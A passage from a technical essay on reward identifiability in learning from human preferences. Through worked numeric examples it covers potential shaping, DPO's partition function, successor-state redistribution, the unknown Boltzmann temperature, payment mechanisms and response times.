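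The score should not change when a designer adds potential shaping. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping always preserves the order of two options if and only if both have the same distribution of start states. Where the distributions differ, they reverse the order with a potential that is positive in the start states more likely under the preferred option and large enough to outweigh that option's lead. In the gamble, the safe run from t0 leads the safe run from s0 by 2 points, so any potential above 2 in t0, with 0 in s0, reverses their order. The researchers therefore fixed the start state when sampling trajectories for a study with human participants.

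Their theorem concerns rankings, which can stay the same when rewards change slightly. With a potential of 1 in t0 and 0 in s0, the run from t0 is still ahead, but by 1 point instead of 2. The Boltzmann probability falls from 0.55 to 0.52, so a learner with exact probabilities would detect the change. Comparing only runs with the same start state prevents irrelevant shaping from affecting a score, but it also removes the only comparisons of whole runs that could show how the start states differ in value.

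### Answers to the same prompt

Preference data for language models usually consist of same-start pairs. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process in which the prompt is the initial state, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a special final token ends the answer. Two answers to the same prompt therefore start from the same initial state. A data set with a million prompts has a million initial states, each with its own unknown constant.

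*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats the whole answer as a single action, so the reward is one number r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x. It calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. This is the same-start class for a process with one transition, from the prompt to a terminal state with potential zero. Shaping then adds −Φ(x) to the reward, so f(x) = −Φ(x).

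Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a chemistry question scores of 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt scores of 2 and 0. Adding 100 to both poems' scores would fit the human choices equally well. Comparisons within each prompt therefore do not determine whether the better chemistry answer deserves a higher score than the worse poem. A trained network's scores can still be compared across prompts, but their relative level comes from the network's design and training.

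The method that *Direct Preference Optimization* introduces, known as DPO, makes use of this freedom. Developers usually train a language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the same model before this stage of training. Let λ be the weight of the penalty. (The paper writes β, which here stands for the inverse temperature.) The best policy gives answer y the probability

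π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) takes a lot of computation because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, without training a separate reward model.

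In effect, DPO selects one reward function from each equivalence class, the one for which Z(x) = 1 for every prompt. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and their rewards are 2 and 0. With λ = 1, Z(x) is about 4.19. Subtracting its logarithm, 1.43, from each reward gives the selected rewards, 0.57 and −1.43. They still differ by 2, and the best policy picks the better answer 88% of the time. If the original rewards had been 102 and 100, the selected rewards and the policy would have been the same.

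Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that Z(x) also cancels without a reference model. They replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output, and the new Z(x) still depends only on the prompt. They use this to explain SimPO, a related training method that needs no reference model.

When each token has its own reward, more reward functions give the same preferences over complete answers. Rafailov and colleagues extend the equivalence class from adding a function of the prompt, f(x), to potential shaping without discounting, in which the potential can take any value at each partial answer. Reward can then move from one token to another as long as the total for each complete answer changes by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so comparing complete answers can't determine how reward is divided among the tokens.

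Rafailov and colleagues inserted two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. When they calculated the reward that a DPO-trained model implied for each token, the erroneous tokens stood out. Such scores can be useful for locating errors, and they present the result as an early, qualitative sign that the model can do so. But the experiment doesn't show that human choices determine the reward for each token, because these token rewards come from the particular reward function that DPO selects from the class. In that function, each token's reward is the change in how well the answer can be expected to turn out, allowing for the penalty. A reward function that placed the whole reward on the final token would imply the same human choices, and DPO would derive the same token scores from it.

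To put scores for different prompts on a common scale, developers would need people to compare answers across prompts, for example whether a chemistry answer is better than a poem. The usual form of DPO could not use these judgements because the two prompts have different values of Z(x), so the difference between their logarithms would remain in the formula.

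## Why reward cannot be moved between successor states

Potential shaping moves reward to earlier or later points in a run. A designer can also move reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. In the gamble, raising the reward for winning from 11 to 21 and lowering the reward for losing from −10 to −20 keeps their average at 0.5, so "risk" is as good a choice as before. An agent would behave the same way under both reward functions, but people would compare the outcomes differently.

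Skalse and colleagues call this change S'-redistribution. A reward function R' is a successor-state redistribution of R if, for every state s and action a,

E[R'(s,a,S')] = E[R(s,a,S')],

where the average runs over the successor state S', with the probabilities that τ gives it after action a in state s. If an action has n possible successors, n − 1 of their rewards can take any value, and the last one has to compensate. The size of the compensation depends on the probabilities. If the agent won only 20% of the time, a rise of 10 in the reward for winning would require a fall of just 2.5 in the reward for losing.

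Impossible transitions have no weight in the average, so changing their rewards doesn't affect it. A mask of impossible transitions is therefore also a redistribution, and it never affects comparisons. The redistributions of interest change the reward for at least one possible transition.

### Q-functions and policies

The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return Q(s,a) of starting in state s, taking action a and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

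Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γQ(S',A')],

where A' is the action that the policy takes in S'. For a given policy, this system of equations has exactly one solution. The rewards enter it only through the averages E[R(s,a,S')], and since a redistribution preserves these averages, it leaves the Q-function unchanged.

Rearranging the equation gives the converse:

E[R(s,a,S')] = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(S',A')].

A learner who knew the Q-function could compute the right side and so find the average reward of every action in every state. The Q-function therefore determines the reward function only up to redistribution (Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and colleagues). In the gamble, the Q-function of the best policy is 2.45 for leaving t0, 0.5 for "risk" and 0 for "safe". Subtracting 0.9 × 0.5 from 2.45 gives the reward of 2 for leaving t0. For "risk", the learner finds an average reward of 0.5 but cannot tell how it is divided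 between winning and losing.

Moving reward between successor states without changing its expected value, called redistribution, does not affect any policy that depends on the rewards only through a Q-function. An optimal policy takes the actions with the highest Q-values. A Boltzmann-rational policy makes errors, and its log-odds of taking one action over another equal β times the difference between their optimal Q-values. The rule for comparisons is similar, but a policy chooses actions before their outcomes are known. With β = 0.1, such an agent takes "risk" about 51% of the time whether the rewards for winning and losing are 11 and −10 or 21 and −20, so even unlimited observation of its choices would not distinguish the two cases. By Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution.

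### Comparing the outcomes

A person who compares two runs sees which successor state occurred. The return of a winning run includes the reward for winning, not the average of the rewards for winning and losing, so it rises from 11 to 21. With β = 0.1, the probability of choosing the win over the safe outcome rises from about 0.75 to 0.89.

The table shows four reward functions that give "risk" the same average reward of 0.5. The second column is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent takes "risk", and the others are probabilities that a person prefers one outcome to another.

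| Rewards for win, lose | Agent takes "risk" | Win over safe | Safe over lose | Win over lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 11, −10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 21, −20 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| −10, 11 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In the last row, losing is better than winning. An agent's behaviour in this process gives no evidence about which of the two outcomes it prefers, but a single comparison of a win with a loss gives some.

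The learner also needs a record of the outcome. Without one, the data would show only that someone compared a risky run with a safe one, not whether the risky run won. If wins and losses appear equally often, people prefer the risky run 51.0% of the time when the rewards are 11 for a win and −10 for a loss, and 50.5% of the time when they are 21 and −20. The percentages are close because the stronger preference for wins almost cancels the stronger aversion to losses. About 12,000 comparisons would be needed to bring the standard error down to the size of the difference between them. Swapping the rewards for winning and losing would not change the percentage, so even unlimited data of this kind could not show whether people prefer winning.

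In practice, moving reward between successor states is hard to detect when one of the outcomes is rare. If an action leads to a jackpot once in a thousand times, raising the jackpot's reward by 10 points while keeping the expected reward the same lowers the reward for the other outcomes by only about 0.01. Only runs with a jackpot would show the change clearly, and a random sample of 1,000 risky runs contains about one. Researchers who care about such an outcome would do better to choose runs that include it and show them to people than to rely on random sampling.

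*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a study of learning rewards from an agent's behaviour, gives a larger example. An agent on a slippery grid that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. Two reward functions both give an average of 1 for "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". One might give 1 for each of the three rightward moves, while the other gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Every policy on this grid has the same expected reward under both functions, but if the grid stopped being slippery, the best direction would be right under the first and left under the second.

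Comparisons easily distinguish the two reward functions. If two runs differ only in their first move, straight right in one and diagonally right in the other, their returns are equal under the first reward function, and people pick each run half the time. Under the second, the run with the straight move has a return 3 points lower, so with β = 0.1 people pick it 43% of the time.

### Why no redistribution stays hidden

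A short proof rules out any redistribution that changes every return by the same amount, including those in larger processes, which these examples do not cover.

Suppose that comparisons of whole runs fail to detect some redistribution. By Theorem 3.9, it must then be a potential shaping on every reachable transition, so some potential Φ satisfies

R'(s,a,s') − R(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Now average both sides over the successors of (s,a). The left side becomes zero, because the change is a redistribution. This leaves

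Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')]

for every reachable state s and every action a. Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ in any reachable state, and take a state where Φ reaches it. All successors of that state are reachable too, so the average of Φ over them cannot exceed M in absolute value. The equation then gives M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be zero. Φ is therefore zero in every reachable state, and R' equals R on every reachable transition.

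In the gamble, the action "safe" leads to a terminal state, where the potential is zero, so Φ(s0) = 0.9 × 0 = 0. The only action in t0 leads to s0, so Φ(t0) = 0 as well.

The proof doesn't require Φ to have the same value in all initial states, so it also applies when we compare only trajectories that share a start. Potential shaping never changes preferences between such trajectories, but every redistribution that changes reachable rewards does. Adding potential shaping cannot fully cancel the redistribution's effect on these preferences. If it did, the sum of the two would be a potential shaping on the reachable transitions. Subtracting the shaping part would show that the redistribution was also a potential shaping there, and by the proof it would then be zero.

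Skalse and Abate use expected returns to prove that only the zero change is both a redistribution and potential shaping. A redistribution adds rewards that average zero for every action, so it doesn't change any policy's expected return from any state. Potential shaping lowers the expected return from s by Φ(s). A change of both kinds must therefore have Φ(s) = 0 in every state s.

With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function has 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 numbers. If there are no terminal states, potential shaping can change it in 10 independent ways and redistribution in 10 × 3 × 9 = 270. When many transitions are impossible, most of those 270 changes affect only rewards for transitions that never happen. But if every action can lead to every state, all 270 affect rewards for transitions that can happen. These changes leave the Q-function the same but alter comparisons between trajectories.

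Skalse and colleagues observe that Q-functions and trajectory returns leave different ambiguities in the reward function, so combining them narrows it down. On reachable transitions, a Q-function and comparisons together determine the reward completely, because any remaining error would have to be both a redistribution and a potential shaping, and only a zero error is both. In the gamble, comparisons leave only the constant k unknown, and the reward for playing safe is −k. The Q-function gives this reward as 0, so k = 0.

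Without discounting, the inequality in the proof reduces to M ≤ M, which is always true. The conclusion still holds if every run eventually ends. Applying the equation for Φ n times shows that Φ(s) equals the expected potential after n more steps, which goes to zero as the chance that the run is still going goes to zero.

### Deterministic transitions and text

If each action in each state has only one possible successor, the average reward is the reward for that successor, so a redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions. A Q-function then determines the reward for every possible transition, which is all that people's comparisons of fragments of any length can reveal. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward on reachable transitions up to potential shaping, as do comparisons of runs with the same start.

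Text generation has deterministic transitions, because the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token. Language models usually pick tokens at random, but this randomness comes from the policy. If "win" and "lose" were two tokens, they would be separate actions with Q-values of 11 and −10, so moving reward from one to the other would change the Q-function.

Transitions become random again when the model interacts with something outside its own text. Suppose it sends a search query that returns a useful page half the time and a useless one otherwise. Whether it should search depends on the average reward of the two results. People who compare transcripts see which page the search returned, so their choices also show how much more they value the useful one.

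### Rewards that ignore the successor state

Many papers write the reward as R(s,a), which does not depend on the successor state. Averaging such a reward over the successors leaves it unchanged, so redistribution cannot turn one reward function of this form into a different one. As Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix, the Q-function then determines the reward function uniquely.

The usual justification for writing rewards as R(s,a) is that replacing R(s,a,s') with its average over successors doesn't change the Q-functions or the expected return of any policy. Skalse and Abate accept this for a single process but point out that the equivalence depends on the transition probabilities of that process. *STARC* (2023), which introduces ways to measure the distance between reward functions, notes that this averaging is itself a redistribution. In the linear algebra terms used by *Identifiability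 and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), redistributions are exactly the changes to the reward whose average over successors is zero.

The justification fails for comparisons. Averaging the rewards in the gamble gives the first row of the table above, where people have no preference between winning and losing. A learner restricted to such rewards could not fit people who choose the win 89% of the time. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), which includes trajectory comparisons as a kind of feedback, defines the return as a sum of rewards that depend on the state, the action and the time step. Under this definition, two runs that differ only in their final state always have the same return. Writing the reward as R(s,a) therefore assumes something about what people care about, and Skalse and colleagues caution that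 this assumption may not be warranted.

A designer can keep this form and still reward outcomes by adding states. Suppose "risk" has no reward and leads to one of two new states, "won" or "lost". In each, the only action is "collect", which ends the run. Collecting earns 12.2 in "won" and −11.1 in "lost", which gives returns of about 11 and −10 after discounting. Every reward now depends only on the state and the action, and people's choices are the same as before.

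Skalse and colleagues write that, with rewards of this form, Boltzmann policies leave the same ambiguity about the reward as Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories. The expanded gamble shows that this isn't always true when transitions are random. Changing the rewards for collecting to 23.3 and −22.2 makes the returns about 21 and −20. The average return from "risk" is still 0.5, so every optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy stays the same. But, as before, the probability that people choose the win over the safe outcome rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

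This change combines potential shaping with a redistribution. A redistribution alone could not produce it, because "collect" has only one successor in each state. A potential of −11.1 in "won" and 11.1 in "lost" produces the new rewards for collecting, but it also adds −10 to the reward for "risk" when the agent wins and 10 when it loses. These two amounts average to zero, so a redistribution can remove them. The original and final reward functions both have the form R(s,a), but the intermediate one does not. The change affects the Q-function, which includes the value of collecting in "won" and "lost", but it does not affect policies, because the agent has no choice to make in those states.

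### Random rewards

So far, each transition has had a fixed reward. Suppose instead that winning gives a reward of either 1 or 21, with equal probability, and that the state "win" is the same in both cases. If people judge a run by its expected return, given its states and actions, they treat this win exactly like one that always gives the average reward, 11. Their comparisons then determine at most the average reward of each transition, not the spread around it.

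Skalse and colleagues compare this ambiguity to redistribution, except that the average is taken over payouts instead of successor states. It does not harm an agent that maximises expected return, because expected return depends only on the averages. It matters for applications where the spread of payouts is important, such as training an agent to avoid large losses.

People who judge a run by its actual payout provide more information. With β = 0.1, they choose a win that paid 21 over the safe outcome 89% of the time, but a win that paid 1 only 52% of the time. A designer can represent this by splitting "win" into two states, "small win" and "big win", with fixed rewards of 1 and 21. Replacing both rewards with 11 is then an ordinary redistribution, which can be detected from comparisons. Whether the ambiguity remains therefore depends on whether people respond to what happened in the run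 or to what they could have expected. Someone who judges the decision to take the risk may also average over winning and losing.

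## How a known temperature fixes the scale

Every result so far assumes that the learner knows β and can divide the log-odds by it. The log-odds of a choice are β(G1 − G2), so β and the rewards affect the data only through their product. For any positive number c, a person with the reward function cR and inverse temperature β/c chooses with the same probabilities as a person with R and β.

Suppose we halve β in the gamble from 0.1 to 0.05 and double the four rewards, from 2, 0, 11 and −10 to 4, 0, 22 and −20. From s0, the win now beats the safe outcome by 22 points, so the log-odds are again 0.05 × 22 = 1.1, and people still choose the win 75% of the time. The safe run from t0 beats the safe run from s0 by 4 points instead of 2, but the log-odds are still 0.2. The log-odds for the other thirteen pairs are also unchanged.

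If the learner knows β, scaling is easy to detect. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies all the log-odds by c, which changes the choice probabilities unless every run has the same return. The equivalence classes that Skalse and colleagues derive for Boltzmann comparisons therefore do not include positive scaling. If β is unknown, each class also includes positive scaling. Comparisons of whole runs then determine the reward function up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions, the same class they find for preferences between lotteries over trajectories.

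The four rewards of the gamble become 2c − 0.1k, −k, 11c − k and −10c − k, with two free numbers instead of one. The learner can still tell that the gap between winning and playing safe is 1.1 times the gap between playing safe and losing, but not how large either gap is. Comparisons of fragments of any length fix k at zero, so they determine the sign of every reward and the ratio between any two, but they leave c free. Knowing the return of a run that begins in a terminal state doesn't determine c either, because that return is zero for every value of c.

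### When a wrong β matters

Suppose the learner assumes a value of β that is wrong. It divides the log-odds by the assumed value, so

learned reward = true reward × (true β / assumed β),

apart from shaping and masks. A learner that overestimates how strongly people respond to each point will underestimate the rewards. Its model still predicts every choice perfectly, so the comparisons give no warning of the mistake.

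The mistake is harmless if the agent only maximises the learned reward. Scaling the reward multiplies every policy's expected return by the same positive number, so the order of the policies stays the same. But designers often weigh the learned reward against something with its own unit. Suppose that taking "risk" uses equipment that costs 0.3 points, which the people comparing runs did not take into account, and the designer subtracts this cost from the learned reward. Under the true reward, "risk" is worth 0.5 more than "safe" on average, so it is still better by 0.2 after the subtraction. If the learner assumes β = 0.2, it halves all the rewards. The average advantage of "risk" drops to 0.25, which is less than the equipment cost, so the agent chooses "safe".

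The table shows the effect of four assumed values of β when the true value is 0.1. The learned rewards are for leaving t0, playing safe, winning and losing, with the safe reward set to 0. The last column leaves out the equipment cost and adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.5.

| Assumed β | Learned rewards | Average advantage of "risk" | Advantage after the cost | Agent with entropy bonus takes "risk" |
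|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4, 0, 22, −20 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 2, 0, 11, −10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 1, 0, 5.5, −5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.2, 0, 1.1, −1 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 52% |

Any assumed β above about 0.167 makes the agent play safe. Assuming too low a β can be just as harmful. If the equipment subtracted 0.6 points, "risk" would be a bad choice, but a learner that assumed β = 0.05 would recommend it. The constant k doesn't affect these choices, because it lowers the rewards for playing safe, winning and losing by the same amount.

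An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its choices over several actions, which keeps the agent exploring. Under the policy that maximizes return plus bonus, the log-odds of taking "risk" equal its average advantage divided by the weight of the bonus. With the true rewards, this is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the learned rewards are smaller, the bonus is stronger relative to them, so the agent chooses more randomly.

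The penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model works in the same way. In the earlier example of two answers with rewards of 2 and 0, the best policy under a penalty weight of 1 picked the better answer 88% of the time. A learner that assumed twice the true β would infer rewards of 1 and 0, and the best policy under the same weight would pick the better answer only 73% of the time. Only the ratio of the reward to the penalty weight matters, so developers who adjust the weight until the model behaves well also correct for a wrong β, perhaps without knowing it. They lose this correction when they reuse the weight with a new reward model.

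Adding two learned rewards can reverse a ranking when the learner assumes the wrong β. Suppose one group of people judges the accuracy of answers with β = 0.5, another judges their brevity with β = 2, and the learner assumes β = 1 for both. One answer is truly 2 points better than another on accuracy and 1 point worse on brevity, so it is 1 point better overall. The learner infers a 1-point advantage on accuracy and a 2-point disadvantage on brevity, and ranks the answer 1 point behind.

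The scale can also matter while the reward function is being fitted. Knox and colleagues generally ignore the temperature, because scaling the reward has the same effect on the choice probabilities as changing it, but they note an exception when the training objective includes terms besides the fit to the choices, such as a penalty on large rewards. Scaling the rewards would change that penalty, but changing the temperature would not.

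### Choosing a unit

The most common solution is to set β to 1. The formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted to human choices does this implicitly, because it contains no β. Setting β to 1 defines one point of reward as the difference in return at which people choose the better option 73% of the time. In this unit, the rewards of the gamble are 0.2, 0, 1.1 and −1, as in the last row of the table. The designer can use these rewards as long as they also convert the equipment cost from 0.3 to 0.03, but that conversion requires the true β.

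Christiano and colleagues centred the learned rewards on zero and gave them a constant standard deviation, which replaced the scale that came from the human choices. They trained several reward networks on different samples of the data and normalised each one before averaging them, so a network with unusually large outputs could not dominate the average. For the simulated robots they also adjusted an entropy bonus, whose effect is more predictable when rewards have a standard size.

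The standard deviation of the rewards depends on which transitions are included. If an agent starts in s0 and always takes "risk", its rewards are 11 and −10 equally often, with a standard deviation of 10.5. If it takes "risk" one time in ten, most of its rewards are 0 and the standard deviation is 3.3. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes winning worth 1.05 more than playing safe in the first case and 3.3 more in the second, although people's preferences are the same in both. If a designer calculates the standard deviation from the agent's experience, the scale will therefore change whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

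Another way to set the unit is to fix the sum of the weights. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt language models to individual users by averaging the parameters of several expert models, each trained on one known reward. They infer the weight of each reward from a user's choices, and require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The choices determine only each weight divided by the temperature. Since the weights sum to 1, these quotients sum to β, the reciprocal of the temperature. If the quotients for two rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, then β is 2 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Shen and colleagues prove that exact choice probabilities identify both the weights and the temperature if the compared answers differ in enough independent ways.

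The proof is correct, but it recovers β only relative to the chosen sum. A user who cared twice as much about both rewards would produce quotients of 3 and 1, and so would a user who responded twice as strongly to each point, so both would get the same estimates. Those estimates are enough for merging models, which requires only the relative weights.

The condition on the answers is hard to meet with little data. One of the tasks, summarising radiology reports, has 29 rewards, so fewer than 29 comparisons cannot identify all the weights and the temperature. The method uses a prior distribution over both to estimate what the choices do not determine. In simulations with users drawn from this prior, 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. These intervals were for the weights divided by the temperature, the quantity that can be inferred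 directly from choices.

Shen and colleagues also depart from the Boltzmann comparison by dividing the reward differences between two answers by the largest of those differences. If two answers differ on only one reward, their log-odds are then the same whether they differ by 2 points or 0.2. In effect, each pair has its own β, and the common temperature describes how consistently the user chooses after the division.

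For comparisons of whole runs, a difference in return, such as the gap between winning and playing safe from s0, is a safer unit than the sum or standard deviation of the rewards, because k-initial potential shaping leaves it unchanged. In the gamble, the true rewards sum to 3, but the equivalent rewards with k = 5 (1.5, −5, 6 and −15) sum to −12.5. The standard deviation also changes, from 7.5 to 7.9. Fixing either quantity would therefore put two reward functions that people's choices cannot distinguish on different scales.

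The amount of noise can also set the scale. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, learn rewards from comparisons of imagined trajectories and test their method on simulated people in tasks such as pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Returns differ greatly in size between these tasks, and in one insulin task a patient's death carries a penalty of 10 trillion points. To make the noise comparable across tasks, they scaled the reward function behind the simulated choices until the mean probability of preferring the better trajectory was 0.9.

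In the gamble, this mean is 0.73 over the fifteen pairs when β = 0.1, and tripling the rewards would raise it to 0.90. If the simulated people compared only runs with the same start, multiplying the rewards by about 1.85 would be enough, because fewer of those pairs are nearly tied. The unit that meets the target therefore depends on which pairs are compared. This doesn't affect the results of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who score the learned rewards by how well they rank trajectories, because scaling never changes a ranking. Observing a mean of 0.9 in real people would not reveal β either, since large rewards with a low β and small rewards with a high β can both produce it.

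### Payments in known units

To measure β, the learner needs to know the size of at least one difference in return already, and money can provide such a difference. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) studies a planner who divides a task among several people, for example by asking households to shift their electricity use. The planner learns each household's costs from comparisons, then sets payments by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Under this rule, nobody gains by misreporting their costs if the planner knows them exactly.

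The scale matters here because the planner minimises the sum of everyone's costs. If the planner assumed β = 1 for every household, those that choose consistently would appear to have high costs and those that choose erratically low ones. The planner would give too much of the work to the erratic households.

Landolt and colleagues assume in the main analysis that the planner knows each household's β, but they drop this assumption in an appendix. From comparisons without payments, the planner can infer only the product of β and the costs. It then offers options with different payments. Because it knows the payments in dollars, it can infer β from the change in the log-odds.

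Suppose one point in the gamble is worth one dollar. Without payments, the log-odds of choosing the win over the safe outcome are 1.1. If the safe outcome comes with an extra $5, they fall to 0.1 × (11 − 5) = 0.6, and the probability of choosing the win falls from 75% to 65%. Dividing the drop of 0.5 by the $5 payment gives β = 0.1, which the learner can use to convert all the other log-odds into dollars.

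Any pair of options would work in principle, but Landolt and colleagues simplify their proof by using two identical options with different payments. With β = 0.1, the model predicts that people would accept an extra $5 only 62% of the time, but real people would almost never turn down free money. An estimate of β from this easy question would be far too high for the harder comparisons, and dividing by it would make every cost look too small. Attaching the payments to the kinds of options that people compare in the rest of the data would work better. Even then, the method assumes that a dollar has the same value to a person whatever the amount, and that payments do not change how carefully people choose.

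The accuracy of the estimated costs also depends on the number of comparisons. The appendix gives a bound on the error in these estimates, with β in the denominator, so the bound is larger when β is small. The costs of someone who chooses almost at random are therefore difficult to learn, even with payments.

### Several people with the same reward

Suppose Ana and Ben share the true rewards of the gamble, but Ana's β is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.2. Ana chooses the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time, and Ben 90% of the time. Ben's log-odds are 2.2, twice Ana's 1.1, and the same ratio holds for every other pair of outcomes. The learner can infer that Ben's β is twice Ana's but not what either value is, because doubling the rewards and halving both βs would leave all the choice probabilities the same. Observing more people would give the learner more ratios, but the common scale would remain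 unknown.

Even the ratio depends on assuming that the two people share a reward function. The households in the study by Landolt and colleagues each have their own costs, so the planner has to measure β separately for each one. In the gamble, the learner can partly check the assumption. Each person has three log-odds that can vary freely, and if Ana and Ben have the same rewards, each of Ben's log-odds must be the same multiple of Ana's. But if Ben cared twice as much as Ana about everything, the data would still pass this check, and the learner would mistake his stronger preferences for a higher β.

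The ratios are still worth estimating instead of pooling the answers. If Ana and Ben each provide half the data, the pooled log-odds are 1.55 for win over safe, 1.42 for safe over lose and 2.72 for win over lose. The first two add up to 2.98 rather than 2.72, so the pooled data fail the cycle test although each person's answers pass it. Fitting a separate β for each person, with one β set to 1, removes the inconsistency.

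### Response times

People often decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so *ResponseRank* uses response times to rank comparisons by strength. Because some people are faster than others, it compares times only within groups, such as the answers from one person. It also uses only the order of the times, which isn't enough to measure β. A choice that took one second counts as stronger than a choice that took two, but not as twice as strong.

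In the gamble, response times might show that people prefer the win to the safe outcome more strongly than they prefer the safe outcome to a loss. The learner can then infer that the first gap is larger than the second, but this is as true of gaps of 11 and 10 as of gaps of 22 and 20. The paper draws on a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which states that if the set of options is rich enough, a complete ordering of the differences between scores determines the scores up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. Response times used this way therefore provide no unit.

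Response times are useful when each pair has only one recorded choice, which reveals the direction of a preference but not its strength. They would add nothing if the exact choice probabilities were known, because those already show which preference is stronger. In simulations, ResponseRank needed between 61% and 83% of the data to match a standard Bradley–Terry model.

The paper also states that its model identifies the scores up to an additive constant, just as the Bradley–Terry model does. Both models set the scale by convention, because their formulas leave out the temperature. Using the times in seconds would not fix the scale either. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision times in psychology, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the average speed is a sensitivity parameter multiplied by the difference in value. A learner could estimate that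 speed but could not separate the sensitivity from the difference in value.

Response times were also a poor guide to strength in the paper's experiment with real data, in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers. On a separate benchmark for reward models, the model that used response times scored 47.2%, compared with 52.6% for the standard model and 47.7% for a model given a random ranking of strengths. The crowdworkers also had to provide other ratings and written justifications, which may have obscured how long they spent on the choice itself. Ranking the comparisons by how far four annotators agreed gave a score of 55.6%. Agreement is a rough estimate of the choice probability, so it provides the same information as repeated comparisons and leaves the scale equally undetermined.

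## What the noise contributes

A judge who never made mistakes would tell the learner less than one who makes Boltzmann errors. If the judge chooses the win over the safe outcome every time, the learner can infer that the win has the higher return, but not by how much. If the judge chooses it 75% of the time and β is 0.1, the learner can infer that the difference is 11 points. The error rate shows the size of the difference because errors become rarer as the difference grows.

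In economists' terms, error-free choices between runs give ordinal information about returns, while Boltzmann choices give cardinal information. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility function ordinal if any increasing transformation of it would serve equally well, so only the order of its values has meaning. A cardinal utility function can only be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so the ratio between two differences in its values also has meaning.

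### The same ranking, opposite decisions

Knox and colleagues devised the gamble to show that the order of outcomes may not be enough to determine the best action. If the reward for winning were 9 instead of 11, an error-free judge would still rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, but the best action would change from "risk" to "safe". With Boltzmann errors and β = 0.1, the probability of choosing the win over the safe outcome would drop from 75% to 71%, which would reveal the change.

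In the original version, s0 is the only initial state, and the ranking is the same for every positive reward for winning. Adding the runs from t0 narrows this range a little. With the other rewards fixed, the six runs keep their order as long as winning is worth between 2 and 20. Below 2, an immediate win would rank below the safe run from t0. Above 20, it would rank above the win from t0, since the two are equal at 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The best action changes when winning is worth 10, which is well within the range.

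Knox and colleagues also give a counterexample without random outcomes, in which people compare single steps. An agent can leave a state by a direct exit, which loses 10 points, or by a two-step detour, with no discounting. The detour is better by 2 points if each of its steps loses 4, and worse by 2 points if each loses 6. An error-free judge prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases.

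From Boltzmann errors, a learner could infer that the gap between the two steps is 6 points in one case and 4 in the other, but not which route is better. Costs of 7 and 13 have the same gap as costs of 4 and 10, but the detour then costs 14 in total and the direct exit is better. Error-free comparisons of the two whole routes would show which is better. When outcomes are not random, an error-free ranking of whole runs always identifies the best run from each start. The size of the differences matters when one action can turn out well or badly, because the learner then has to weigh the gain against the loss.

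### What an error-free ranking leaves open

Skalse and colleagues give two bounds for error-free rankings of fragments of any length (Theorem 3.10). Positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions never change such a ranking. The only other changes that can leave it the same are zero-preserving monotonic transformations, which keep the rewards of all transitions in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero. Anything else changes the ranking, because it includes single-transition fragments and the empty fragment, which together determine the order and sign of every reward.

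The class can lie at either bound or in between, depending on the process. Consider a process with one state and two actions, a1 with reward 1 and a2 with reward 1 + γ. Taking a1 twice has the same return as taking a2 once. An error-free judge is indifferent between them, and this tie forces R(a2) = (1 + γ)R(a1), so only the scale remains unknown. (The printed proof has the two actions the wrong way round in this equation.)

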